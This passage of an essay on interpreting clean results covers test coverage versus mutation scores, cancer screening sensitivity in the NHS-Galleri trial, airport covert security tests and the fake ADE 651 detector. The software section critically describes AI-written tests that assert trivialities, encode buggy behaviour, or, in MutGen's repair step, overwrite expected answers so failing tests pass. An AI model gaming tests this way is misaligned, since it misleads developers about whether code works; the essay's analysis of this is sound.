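Most of these correlations are high, partly because a suite of 1,000 tests will run more code and kill more mutants than a suite of three. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, every correlation fell. For Joda Time, the correlation dropped to practically zero. For Apache POI, the correlation with the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. In general, coverage remained a moderate guide to the raw score but a poor one to the normalised score.

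As a shortcut, Inozemtseva and Holmes treated every mutant that survived the developers' full test suite as equivalent to the original program and excluded it, which may have affected these results. For Apache POI, this removed 35 percent of the mutants, probably including many real faults that the developers' tests could not detect.

They also found that stricter kinds of coverage predicted the scores no better than statement coverage, and suggested that the aviation rule may add expense without adding quality. I think their evidence for this is weak, because they measured a close relative of MC/DC, and even the developers' full suites reached only 9 to 70 percent coverage by that measure, while the aviation rule requires 100 percent.

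At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, reported an apparently opposite result. They compared 232 Java projects, using the test suite that each project's developers had written, and found that statement coverage predicted the mutation score very well (τ = 0.82). The mutation score was typically about 0.87 times the coverage, and this rule accounted for 94 percent of the variation in scores, although that figure is inflated because they forced the fitted line through zero. For suites generated by the tool Randoop, the figures were lower, at 0.54 and 72 percent.

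The two results are compatible. Gopinath and colleagues compared projects whose tests covered anywhere from almost none of the code to almost all of it. If tests run only a tenth of a program, they can't kill the mutants in the other nine tenths, so very low coverage guarantees a low raw mutation score. Inozemtseva and Holmes asked the harder question of whether coverage predicts which of two equally large suites for the same program is better. Groce and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the study of 232 projects, warn that coverage may predict mutation scores better than it predicts the detection of real bugs. Mutation tools plant faults in nearly every statement, but real bugs may be distributed differently.

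Holmes and Gopinath, from the two opposing teams, later worked together on *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which disputes the practice of comparing random suites of equal size. Developers often add a test because some code lacks one, rather than drawing a fixed number of tests from a pool, so coverage and suite size grow together. Holding size constant may therefore remove part of the benefit of aiming for coverage.

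Chen and colleagues also found a statistical problem in studies of real bugs, where a suite either detects the bug or doesn't. In one example from the Closure Compiler, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detect the bug, so a suite made of a random tenth of all the tests will detect it about 91 percent of the time. Because so few of these suites miss the bug, even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.56, which a reader would take as moderate. This criticism applies less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who used graded mutation scores.

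Chen and colleagues then ran a different experiment on 231 real bugs. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it ran code that the earlier ones had not. These suites were more likely to detect the bug than random suites of the same size. Until the suites reached full coverage, choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by mutants killed. After that, no test could add coverage, and the best way to choose more tests was by whether they killed new mutants.

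They also shrank test suites that already detected a bug. Removing tests while keeping coverage the same made the suites substantially less likely to detect it, but most suites still found it when the set of killed mutants stayed the same. Two suites can therefore have identical coverage even though only one finds the bug.

### What a coverage figure can support

Low coverage shows what is untested, whichever side is right about the correlations. If a suite never runs 40 percent of the statements, it cannot detect a fault that appears only when one of those statements runs. A clean result is therefore no evidence that such faults are absent (its likelihood ratio is 1).

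If faults are spread evenly over a program's statements, coverage is an upper limit on sensitivity, like the share of the network analysed in the deception-circuit example. The true sensitivity may be far lower. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a language model wrote tests that ran every line and branch of a function but detected only 4 percent of its mutants (copies of the function with small deliberate changes). Calculating a similar limit for a neural network requires a unit to count, and neural networks have no agreed equivalent of the statement.

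### Coverage as a target

Many companies require a minimum level of coverage. Developers can reach it by calling untested functions without checking what they return. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program, but advise against treating it as a quality target.

Wang and colleagues compared several automated test writers on 100 programming puzzles of medium or high difficulty. These included EvoSuite, which searches for tests that increase coverage, and the language model Llama 3.3. The researchers also built MutGen, a system that gives Llama 3.3 a list of mutants its tests have not killed and asks it to repair tests that fail.

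| Test writer | Average line coverage | Average mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 99.0% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.3 without mutant information | 96.3% | 69.9% |
| MutGen | 98.4% | 89.1% |

EvoSuite had the highest coverage of the three and the lowest mutation score. A company that compared them on coverage alone would have chosen EvoSuite, whose tests missed the most planted faults. Coverage and mutation score also diverged at Meta, where developers used mutants to guide AI-written tests. According to *RM -RF* (2026), many of the tests they accepted added no line coverage but substantially raised the mutation score.

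MutGen's 89.1 percent also needs some caution, because the system wrote its tests after seeing descriptions of the same kinds of mutants that later determined its score. Its repair step is more worrying. When a test fails because the program's answer differs from the expected one, MutGen instructs the model to replace the expected answer with the program's. For the faulty discount function, a correct test would expect 180 for a price of 200 and would fail. The repair step would change the 180 to 190, and the test would pass. This did little harm in the experiment, which used programs believed to be correct, but on a program with unknown bugs it would alter the tests that had found the bugs so that they passed.

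### Tests written by AI from faulty code

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines which cases AI-written tests leave out. Four language models wrote 14,320 sets of tests for 895 complex Java functions. Where a function took a true-or-false input, the tests that ran successfully tried each value about 93 percent of the time. They tried a missing value ("null") in only 35 percent of the cases where one was possible, and a negative number in only 24 percent.

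Complete branch coverage can still leave such gaps. Suppose a function first checks whether a piece of text is missing or empty. One test with empty text and another with ordinary text produce both outcomes, so they fully cover the check's branches, but neither tries missing text. MC/DC would require that case, so the stricter measure can matter here, even though it made little difference in the random test suites of 2014.

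The weakest checking was in *catch blocks*, the code that runs after something has gone wrong. When Shi and colleagues emptied these blocks, the tests detected the change only 10 percent of the time. An ordinary mutation score may not reveal this, because the popular mutation tool PIT could produce mutants for only 45 percent of the catch blocks and 1.4 percent of the statements that deliberately raise an error. A high score covers only the places where the tool can plant a fault.

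One of the four methods for generating tests returned a placeholder in 1,073 of its 3,580 attempts, and the placeholder checked only that "true" is true. Another 623 sets of tests failed because they expected wrong answers, but a coverage tool can still count the code that runs before a test fails as covered.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines whether coverage predicts how well tests detect real bugs. Eleven language models wrote 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a known bug and a corrected version. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

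When the models saw the corrected code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. That figure comes from only 13 data points, and some models account for two of them because they ran in two modes. Among suites written by the same model, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was typically below 0.2. Coverage could therefore help a company choose a model, but would hardly help it compare batches of that model's tests.

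When the models were given the buggy code instead, coverage was a poor guide in every comparison. Anyone looking for bugs in an existing program is in this situation. One of the methods checks whether two pieces of text are the same. The buggy version wrongly returns "no" if the program stores the two pieces in different ways. A model wrote a test requiring "yes" when given the corrected version, but one requiring "no" when given the buggy version. The second test runs the faulty line, checks the result and passes, but it will fail once somebody fixes the bug.

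The models in these studies are older than the best ones now available, which may write better tests. But a coverage tool would still count code as covered even if the test that ran it expects the wrong answer. Mutation testing doesn't solve this either, because it starts from a suite that passes on the current program. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this excludes the tests that expose an existing bug. To find such bugs, the expected answers have to come from something other than the code, such as its documentation or a person who knows that 10 percent off 200 is 180.

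## Cancer screening and the meaning of a negative result

Cancer screening programmes test people who have no symptoms, to find tumours while they are easier to treat. Nearly everyone tests negative, the medical term for a clean result. Surgeons don't operate on these people to look for missed tumours, just as the valve factory didn't cut open the valves that passed. But many of the cancers that a test misses go on to cause symptoms, so a programme can estimate its miss rate by recording later diagnoses among the people who tested negative.

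### Counting interval cancers

An *interval cancer* is a cancer diagnosed after a negative screening test and before the next test is due. Researchers count these cancers by checking everyone who tested negative against a cancer registry, which lists the cancers diagnosed in a region or country. If a test finds 60 cancers and doctors diagnose another 40 before the next round, the test's estimated sensitivity is 60 percent.

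British bowel screening used to rely on a kit sent to people by post. They returned stool samples, which a laboratory checked for traces of blood. Some bowel tumours don't bleed enough for the test to detect. According to Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result and potential impact on future*, UK pilot programmes and trials reported that the test missed between 30 and 50 percent of cancers.

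Interval cancers give only a rough count of the cancers a test missed. Some started growing after the test, and the count leaves out missed cancers that cause no symptoms before the next round. McGill's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* describes a 51-year-old firefighter who tested negative on a blood test called Galleri, then learned from an MRI scan that he had a very early kidney cancer. Without the scan, the tumour might have gone unnoticed for more than a year, in which case a study that followed him for 12 months would have counted his result as a correct negative.

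A longer follow-up after a test includes more of the slow-growing cancers that were already present, but also more that developed later. In *CA125 test result, test-to-diagnosis interval, and stage in ovarian cancer at diagnosis*, Funston, Mounce and colleagues (2021) chose 12 months as a compromise in a study of a blood test for ovarian cancer. They decided against six months because women with normal results waited longer for a diagnosis. A shorter period would therefore have left out more of the cancers that the test missed than of those it caught, making the test look better than it is.

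### The NHS-Galleri trial

NHS-Galleri, a trial in England whose main results were announced in May 2026, shows how much these details matter. The Galleri test, made by the US company GRAIL, checks fragments of DNA in the blood for chemical patterns typical of tumours. Researchers took blood from 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 and invited them back for two more yearly samples. They tested the blood of a random half and stored the rest. People who tested positive went to hospital for further tests.

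Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test in the randomized controlled NHS-Galleri*, counted a cancer as missed if someone tested negative and then had a new cancer diagnosed within 12 months of giving the blood sample. These are the totals for all three rounds:

| | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer within 12 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 937 | 864 | 1,801 |
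| Negative | 2,114 | 193,231 | 195,345 |
| Total | 3,051 | 194,095 | 197,146 |

The sensitivity is 937 out of 3,051, or 30.7 percent. The false alarm rate is 0.45 percent, which medical papers usually report as a *specificity* of 99.55 percent. The test was positive 0.91 percent of the time, and 52.0 percent of positive results led to a cancer diagnosis.

Before the blood test, a participant's chance of a cancer diagnosis within a year (the base rate) was 3,051 out of 197,146, or 1.55 percent. After a negative result, it was 2,114 out of 195,345, or 1.08 percent. A negative result was therefore correct 98.9 percent of the time, but telling every participant "you don't have cancer" without testing them would have been correct 98.5 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a negative result was 0.70, so it lowered the odds of cancer by 30 percent.

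The NHS-Galleri trial's explanation for the public, *How accurate was the test?*, gives the sensitivity, the specificity, the share of positive results and the chance of cancer after a positive result. It doesn't give the chance of cancer after a negative result, although about 99 percent of people tested get one. A hurried reader could easily mistake the specificity, 99.55 percent, for the chance that someone with a negative result has no cancer, but it is the share of people without cancer who tested negative.

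Readers can use the published figures to calculate the share of negative results that missed a cancer. If 0.91 percent of tests were positive and 52.0 percent of those were right, 0.47 percent of all tests found a cancer. These were 30.7 percent of the cancers, so 1.54 percent of all tests were of people with cancer (the exact counts give 1.55). The test missed the cancer in the remaining 1.07 percent. Dividing this by the 99.09 percent of tests that were negative shows that 1.08 percent of negative results missed a cancer.

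### Averages over rounds and types of cancer

These percentages are per test, so someone who attended every round appears in the table three times. Counting each person once gives a lower figure. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,637 people in the test group had a cancer diagnosis by the end of follow-up, and a positive Galleri result led to 937 of these diagnoses, or 25.8 percent. The 3,637 people include those who skipped a round and those diagnosed more than a year after their last sample.

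Sensitivity also fell from 37.2 percent in the first round to 27.1 percent in the second and 26.7 percent in the third. The first round included tumours that had built up before screening began, so the later rounds better indicate how a permanent yearly programme would perform.

Repeated negative results did not lower the risk of a cancer diagnosis in the following year. That risk was 1.02 percent after a negative result in the first round of screening and 1.14 percent after one in the third, when most people with a negative result had already had two. Each test can detect only the tumours present that day, and new ones keep developing.

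The differences between types of cancer are much larger. Galleri detected 32 of 36 liver and bile duct cancers, but only 4 of 157 melanomas. A negative result therefore cuts the odds of liver or bile duct cancer by almost 90 percent and the odds of melanoma by about 2 percent, so it offers almost no reassurance to someone worried about a changing mole.

### Cancers missing from the count

In the first round, the test detected 419 cancers and missed 708 that doctors diagnosed within 12 months. A year later, it detected another 261. Neal and colleagues acknowledge that cancers found in later rounds can include some that an earlier test missed. The table normally counts such a cancer as a correct negative in the earlier round and a detection in the later one, which improves the test's measured performance both times.

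If 130 of those 261 cancers were already present in the first round, the first-round sensitivity would be 419 out of 1,257, or 33 percent instead of 37. Some of the 702 cancers that the second-round test missed may also have been present then, which would lower it further. But some of the 708 first-round misses may have been new tumours, which would raise it.

Hospital investigations also make the test look more accurate than it is. When doctors follow up a positive result, they may find a slow-growing tumour that would not have caused symptoms for years, and this counts as a success for the test. If someone with an identical tumour tests negative, nobody investigates, so the tumour isn't counted as a miss.

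The control group, whose blood stayed in storage, offers a rough check on the 30.7 percent figure. In that group, 3,110 people had cancers found outside any screening, compared with 2,464 in the test group. The test therefore caught only about 21 percent of the cancers that would otherwise have surfaced this way. Missed appointments and the extra months of follow-up after the last round probably explain part of the gap. Even so, 30.7 percent is more likely to overestimate than underestimate the share of existing cancers that the test detects.

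### Did finding more cancers help?

A screening test can find cancers without helping patients if treatment would have worked just as well later or would not have worked at all. Doctors classify cancers from stage I, when the tumour is small and confined to one organ, to stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. The trial's main goal was to reduce the number of stage III and IV cancers among 12 types that cause more than 60 percent of cancer deaths. The researchers had projected a fall of about 20 percent under the scenario they thought most likely.

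The trial found no reduction in such cancers, with 706 people affected in the test group and 688 in the control group. The rate ratio was 1.03, and its 95 percent confidence interval, 0.92 to 1.14, excludes anything close to the projected benefit.

The secondary results are more encouraging. The rate of stage IV cancers was 14 percent lower in the test group, with a confidence interval from 26 percent lower to no difference. The gap was wider in the second and third rounds, at 22 and 26 percent. Stage III cancers were more common in the test group, with 360 people compared with 287 in the control group. Sasieni and colleagues suggest that the test may have caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV, which could be a benefit. But the trial missed its main goal, which under its statistical plan ruled out formal tests of the other results, so they treat the stage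 IV figures as descriptive.

The test group also had more stage I and II cancers of the 12 types, 647 against 559. The extra cases could be cancers found sooner, or they could reflect *overdiagnosis*, the detection of tumours that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up should help to tell these apart. The researchers also plan to compare cancer deaths, although the trial wasn't large enough to do so reliably.

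GRAIL funded the trial and shared responsibility for its design and analysis with an academic trials unit. In May, the University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers* put the stage IV result in its headline and mentioned further down that the trial had missed its main goal. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the main results in September, alongside an editorial. The editorial, as quoted in Levin-Scherz (2026), *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test is ready for screening whole populations.

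### What people take a negative result to mean

A negative result could also do harm if it leads people to ignore symptoms they develop later. Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2018), in *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*, interviewed 26 people in Scotland and England whose bowel cancer was diagnosed after a negative stool test. The interviewees had trusted the result as an "all clear". Their result letters had advised them to see a doctor if they developed symptoms, and some remembered this advice.

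Most of them didn't suspect cancer when their symptoms began. They blamed piles, a stomach bug or their age, and many never thought about the screening result. For those who did consider cancer, the result sometimes contributed to a delay. One woman assumed she had a minor tear because "if there was anything wrong it would show up in the screening". A man who remembered the letter's warning said he had let the negative result be "another excuse not to go". But another man saw his doctor promptly about bleeding because the leaflet said not to ignore it.

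These interviews show that a negative result can contribute to delay, but not how often it does. Everyone interviewed had cancer, and only about half of those invited took part. Participants were recalling their reasoning after learning the diagnosis, and most believed they had gone to the doctor promptly. The interviews also had no comparison group of unscreened patients, who often explain away early symptoms too.

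For their 2016 study, Barnett and colleagues held six focus groups with 35 people who had recently tested negative. Some understood the remaining risk well. In three of the groups, participants compared the result to an MOT, Britain's annual car inspection, which one man described as valid on the day, "and after that things start falling off again". Others were surprised to hear that a negative result didn't rule out cancer, even though their letters had said so.

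When asked why the test might be wrong, participants tended to talk about human error. They seldom mentioned that some tumours don't bleed enough for the test to detect them. Someone who thinks only a laboratory mistake could make a negative result wrong will see little reason to doubt one from a careful laboratory, but even a perfectly careful laboratory will miss a tumour that doesn't bleed enough.

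Many participants said that a negative result wouldn't affect whether they saw a doctor about symptoms, and they more often expected it to delay other people than themselves. Some thought they might wait a little longer, but not if the symptoms persisted. These were predictions about imagined symptoms, and people may behave differently when they have real ones.

### Evidence that reassurance delays diagnosis

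Most of the research concerns people who already had symptoms when a doctor examined them. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of patients who went to a doctor with possible cancer symptoms and received an all-clear. It excluded screening because people without symptoms may react differently.

Many patients in these studies said the earlier all-clear had led them to dismiss later symptoms, sometimes years afterwards. In a survey of 3,005 women with breast symptoms, the most common reason for not seeing a doctor about a lump, given by 15.7 percent, was having already seen one about it. But some patients who did not feel reassured also stayed away, because a doctor had not taken them seriously the first time and they were afraid of looking foolish.

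In one of the review's studies, of 242 people with bowel cancer, those who first received a different diagnosis waited 10.2 months for the right one, compared with 2.4 months for the others. This shows that a wrong all-clear is associated with a later diagnosis, but the 10.2 months may include time doctors spent treating the wrong condition, so the figure doesn't measure how long patients put off going back to a doctor. Most of the review's 19 studies were small and retrospective, and had no control group.

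Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues (2000), in *False-negative results in screening programmes*, concluded that missed cases might delay the detection of breast and cervical cancer. They found little evidence about the psychological consequences in any programme. The later interviews added first-hand accounts but no estimate of how common the problem is. It is well established that some patients put off seeing a doctor and attribute the delay to a negative result. It is plausible but unproven that screening causes many such delays or that the delays lead to deaths.

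The ovarian cancer study by Funston and colleagues shows why a delay alone doesn't prove harm. They examined the records of 456 women in England who were diagnosed with ovarian cancer within a year of a CA125 blood test at their general practice. Doctors use this test for women with possible symptoms. The 105 women whose results were normal typically waited 64 days for a diagnosis, compared with 35 days for those with abnormal results.

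Yet among women whose cancer stage was recorded, 86 percent of those with normal results had early-stage disease at diagnosis, compared with 35 percent of those with abnormal results. About half of the tumours in women with normal results were a slow-growing type with a good outlook, but the pattern held when the researchers excluded these. The test tends to miss the less dangerous cancers, so the women who waited longer were mostly those least at risk from a delay. This is reassuring about CA125, but it doesn't show that waiting was harmless, because some of these women might have done better with an earlier diagnosis. The study also couldn't separate delays by patients from delays by doctors. National guidance recommended an ultrasound scan after an abnormal result but gave no advice about what to do after a normal one.

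In NHS-Galleri, the test group had 225 emergency cancer diagnoses, 21 percent fewer than the 286 in the control group. Patients diagnosed in an emergency tend to survive for less time. The lower number might look like stronger evidence against harmful reassurance, because emergency diagnoses should have become more common if negative results had led many people to ignore their symptoms.

But the trial couldn't have detected this kind of harm, because it told participants their results only if they were positive. Those who heard nothing might have tested negative, or their blood might have been stored untested. The NHS-Galleri website explains that people who know which group they are in might change how they behave about their health. Withholding negative results allows a fair comparison of the test's ability to find cancer, but it also removes any reassurance that a negative result would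 bring. In a national programme, about 99 out of 100 results would be negative and people would presumably be told, so the fall in emergencies might be smaller than in the trial.

If a tenth of the 2,114 people whose cancers the test missed had known their result and put off seeing a doctor because of it, that would be about 211 people, compared with 937 whose cancers the test found. None of these studies measured this proportion. A trial could measure it by testing everyone's blood, informing everyone who tests positive, and telling only a random half of the others that their result was negative.

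## Security checkpoints and detectors with high miss rates

Security checkpoints get almost no feedback on their misses, whereas cancer screening programmes can count many of theirs because the patients later fall ill. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screened more than 906 million air passengers in the United States in 2025, according to *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), a statement to Congress by an airline association. Hardly any of those passengers meant to attack a flight, so there are very few misses to learn from.

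### Quiet years and seized guns

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that one passenger tries to carry a bomb onto an aircraft. Suppose also that any bomb that gets past the checkpoint explodes. The table compares a detector that catches 90 percent of bombs with one that catches none.

| What happens in a year | Good detector | Useless detector |
|---|---|---|
| No bomb found, no explosion | 90% | 90% |
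| Bomb found | 9% | 0% |
| Explosion | 1% | 10% |

A quiet year is equally likely with either detector, so it gives no information about which one the airport has, however many passengers went through. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is 35 percent, and if the airport has the useless detector, the first evidence of that would be an explosion.

Screeners learn about false alarms when they open a bag and find a harmless object, but they rarely see evidence of a miss. The feedback they get therefore gives them a reason to become less suspicious.

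In June 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, ended Quiet Skies, a programme that tracked selected passengers and cost $200 million a year. In the title of its announcement, the department complained that the programme had never prevented a terrorist attack (cited in a letter from the House Oversight Committee, 2025). There may have been good reasons to end the programme, but even one able to catch every attacker would have had the same record if no attacker came along.

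Counts of seized weapons don't show what share of weapons screeners find, because they leave out the ones screeners missed. Suppose screeners seize 1,000 guns in a year. If they find 90 percent of guns, about 110 got through. If they find 5 percent, 19,000 did. A rise in seizures could mean that screeners are finding a larger share or that passengers are bringing more guns. Some of the seized guns also belong to people who forgot to take them out of a bag, and finding those is weak evidence that screeners would find one that somebody has hidden.

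### Covert tests at US airports

Undercover tests can measure a checkpoint's miss rate, because the testers know how many mock weapons they carried in. In 2015, testers from the DHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, got banned items through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. ABC News reported the leaked results in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). Government officials then confirmed the figures to CNN, according to the local television station WTVR (2015).

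Three detections in 70 attempts give a sensitivity of 4.3 percent. The sample is small, but if the attempts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 1 to 12 percent. Even if screeners had never stopped a harmless passenger, a clean result would have lowered the odds that someone was carrying such an item by only about 4 percent.

One defence of the screeners is that the testers were harder to catch than a real attacker would be. After an earlier failed test in 2013, John Pistole, then head of the TSA, called the testers "super terrorists", according to International Business Times's report on the 2015 leak. DHS responded to the leak by saying that such numbers "never look good out of context".

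The inspector general, John Roth, rejected this defence. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* reports that Roth told Congress the auditors had no "specialized background or training". In testimony that November, Roth (2015) said that the tests reflected real-world conditions, that results were consistent across every airport, and that the failures involved technology and procedures as well as human error. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that Roth also said the agency's internal tests had produced similar results.

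Roth's evidence seems stronger to me than Pistole's phrase, but outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing how the testers chose and hid their items. The 4.3 percent figure is the screeners' sensitivity to those items, hidden in those ways. Screeners may catch a much larger share of pistols that passengers forgot they were carrying, just as the valve inspector caught a larger share of surface cracks than of all cracks.

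The inspector general's office tested checkpoints again in 2017. Bach (2017), in *TSA Airport Checks Are ‘Disturbingly’ Bad at Spotting Weapons*, reports a failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80 percent. This figure also came from an unnamed source who spoke to ABC News, which reported that the TSA accepted the findings. Bach calls the result an improvement on 2015, and it may be, but the leak didn't include the number of attempts, and the lower rate could also reflect easier tests.

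Between 2009 and the time of one audit, the TSA spent $540 million on equipment for screening checked baggage and $11 million on training. The inspector general's office testified that its covert tests found no improvement over that period (DHS OIG, 2019).

### Problems with the tests themselves

The TSA also runs its own covert tests, and for years these made its screeners look better than they were. According to Zenko, a 2016 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that screeners at 40 airports had done better when local TSA staff ran the tests than when outside contractors did. A screener who recognises the tester can pass without being good at finding weapons, and local managers had trouble finding testers the screeners didn't know. Some resorted to new recruits, the National Guard or FBI staff.

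The TSA redesigned its tests in 2016. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared the detection rates from tests run by airport staff with those from the same tests run by headquarters staff, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. It concluded that the office responsible for these tests still couldn't ensure the quality of its results. That office also chose what to test largely by professional judgement, without using the TSA's assessment of the most likely threats. A second TSA office, which did use that assessment, produced sound results. The public report omits all detection rates because DHS had classified them.

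Since 2015 the second office had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new process for resolving them, but by September 2018 none had been formally resolved. In some cases officials had taken up to seven months to decide which office should start work. GAO made nine recommendations, and the TSA agreed to all of them.

### Keeping shoes on

In December 2001, Richard Reid tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to Miami. In 2006, the TSA began requiring passengers to take off their shoes at checkpoints (Michigan Public, *Shoes off at the airport?*, 2025). Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the rule on 8 July 2025, saying "we have the technology now". Equipment differed between airports, but Noem said the department had evaluated it at each one and was "fully confident" in the screening (Ali, *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening*,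 2025).

The inspector general's office was covertly testing checkpoints at about that time. On 26 August Inspector General Joseph Cuffari sent Noem an urgent notice about one finding. The details are classified, so the public knows of them only through journalists and members of Congress. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the final report, that some of the TSA's full-body scanners "can't scan shoes" (quoted in Raw Story's *Kristi Noem caught covering up key flaw in her own security policy*). Some later accounts, such as CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*, describe the finding as applying to TSA scanners in general.

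If the reports are right, those scanners can't inspect shoes. A clean scan then provides no evidence about whether a shoe contains a bomb (a likelihood ratio of 1), however well the scanner works on the rest of the body. Passengers used to take off their shoes so that staff could X-ray them, which covered that gap. DHS ended this check because it trusted a detector that apparently couldn't replace it at some checkpoints.

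CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (March 2026) reports that DHS then classified the finding as top secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Cuffari wrote that his office had been unable to discuss the substance of the audit with the TSA since 18 September 2025. Noem told lawmakers under oath that DHS had carried out all the recommendations, but Cuffari said he had received no evidence of this.

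In April 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the TSA bring back the old rule. In her letter, published by her office in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem's Reckless 'Shoes On' Airport Screening Policy*, she said that the TSA had missed a legal deadline of 30 January for setting out its response, although its acting head had testified to reading the final report in November and agreeing with it. The policy was still in force on 18 November, when Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing that it had never put anyone at risk (Price 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*).

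The lack of a shoe bombing since July 2025 is very weak support for Mullin's claim, as any quiet period would be. Letting people keep their shoes on might still be the right decision, because attacks of this kind are extremely rare and the old rule inconvenienced hundreds of millions of passengers a year. But that is an argument for accepting a small risk, whereas DHS told the public that its technology had dealt with the risk.

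### The ADE 651

The ADE 651 was a handheld wand with a swivelling antenna and no power source, and it could not detect anything. Its British maker, ATSC, claimed that it could detect explosives, drugs, ivory and truffles from up to a kilometre away by "electrostatic magnetic ion attraction". Researchers who tested it found that it did no better than chance, according to The Intercept.

Iraq bought more than 7,000 of these devices for tens of millions of dollars while car bombs were killing large numbers of people. *The Doghouse*, a 2009 post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a news report that nearly every police checkpoint had one and that the devices had normally replaced physical inspections of vehicles.

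This replacement caused much of the harm. Suppose police would find half of the bombs if they searched every car. If they instead search only the cars the wand points at, and it points at one car in ten at random, they will find 5 percent. Some searches would still find bombs, and officers who saw this happen might reasonably think that the wand worked. The inspector general of Iraq's Interior Ministry said that the devices created "a false sense of security" that contributed to hundreds of civilian deaths.

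Unlike American airport screeners, the Iraqi police had plenty of real bombs to learn from, but users had an excuse for each kind of error. When the wand pointed at a car with no explosives in it, the police could blame perfume, air freshener or the driver's gold fillings. The wand's defenders also blamed errors on the operator, who supposedly had to be rested, have a steady pulse and body temperature, and walk on the spot to "charge" the device. These excuses meant that no result at a checkpoint could count against the wand, so ordinary use was never a severe test in Mayo's sense.

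A fair test would have cost little. Someone could have hidden explosives in one of ten identical boxes, asked a rested operator to find them, and repeated this 20 times, with nobody in the room knowing which box held them. With a useless wand, the operator would pick the right box about twice by chance. James Randi, a well-known debunker of paranormal claims, offered a million dollars to anyone who could show that the device worked, under conditions they could help to set.

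A BBC investigation in 2010 led to an export ban, and a British court later sentenced the seller, James McCormick, to ten years in prison. Hotels in the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh were reportedly still using the device in 2015.

### Security theatre

In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) calls measures like these *security theatre*, meaning that they "make people feel more secure without doing anything to actually improve their security". His examples include office guards who check that visitors have photo ID, and the National Guard troops who stood in US airports after the 11 September 2001 attacks with no bullets in their guns. He also criticises checks designed around the last plot, such as screening shoes, because attackers can switch to another method or target. He would rather spend the money on intelligence and investigation, which can stop a plot whatever its method.

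By this definition, a checkpoint that catches 5 or 20 percent of hidden weapons isn't pure theatre, but passengers who assume it catches nearly all of them still have false assurance.

Some people defend security theatre because it makes the public less afraid. Schneier defended some of it in *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007), although CNET's *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (2008) complained that he had often called it universally bad, as though psychology didn't matter. The 2007 essay describes a hospital that put electronic tags on newborn babies to set off an alarm if anyone carried them out. A baby's chance of abduction was only about 1 in 375,000, so he thought the tags mainly calmed parents who were more worried than they needed to be. He considers security theatre worthwhile when it brings people's fear closer to the real risk, but harmful when it makes them feel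 safer than they are.

Applying that standard requires a separate estimate of the risk. Hospitals had such an estimate because people notice and report a missing baby. Air passengers can also be confident that nobody will bomb their flight, but mainly because so few people try. If more people tried, a checkpoint with a high miss rate would give passengers little protection, and their confidence in it might keep them from demanding a better one.

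A useless detector can also deter attackers who believe in it. Schneier suspected that even the ADE 651 made it harder to recruit suicide bombers, who would have to stay calm while a guard pointed it at them. Deterrence lowers the base rate of attackers but not the miss rate for those who still come, and it fades once attackers learn what the detector can do. This is a reason to keep miss rates from the public, but it doesn't justify withholding a weakness from the agency that has to fix it, as DHS reportedly did with the finding about shoes.

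## Financial audits and what a clean opinion covers

Airline passengers never learn how thorough a checkpoint is, but auditors publish a report in standard wording that states what they examined and how sure they are. Readers still often assume a clean report covers more than it does.

In a financial audit, an accounting firm checks a company's *financial statements*, the yearly figures for what the company earned, owns and owes. The company's managers prepare these statements, and the company pays the auditor.

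### From materiality to the opinion

Auditors first decide how large an error has to be to matter. An error is *material* if it could change the decisions of someone relying on the financial statements. A common starting point for the threshold is 5 percent of profit before tax, or $5 million for a company that reports $100 million. Errors that add up to less than this usually don't affect the opinion.

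The auditors then work out where errors are most likely and look at the company's *controls*, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment. They also collect evidence, mostly from samples. Suppose the books show that customers owe the company $200 million. In one common method, the auditors draw a sample in which every dollar has the same chance of selection, so large debts are more likely to be picked. They then write to the selected customers to ask whether they owe the money.

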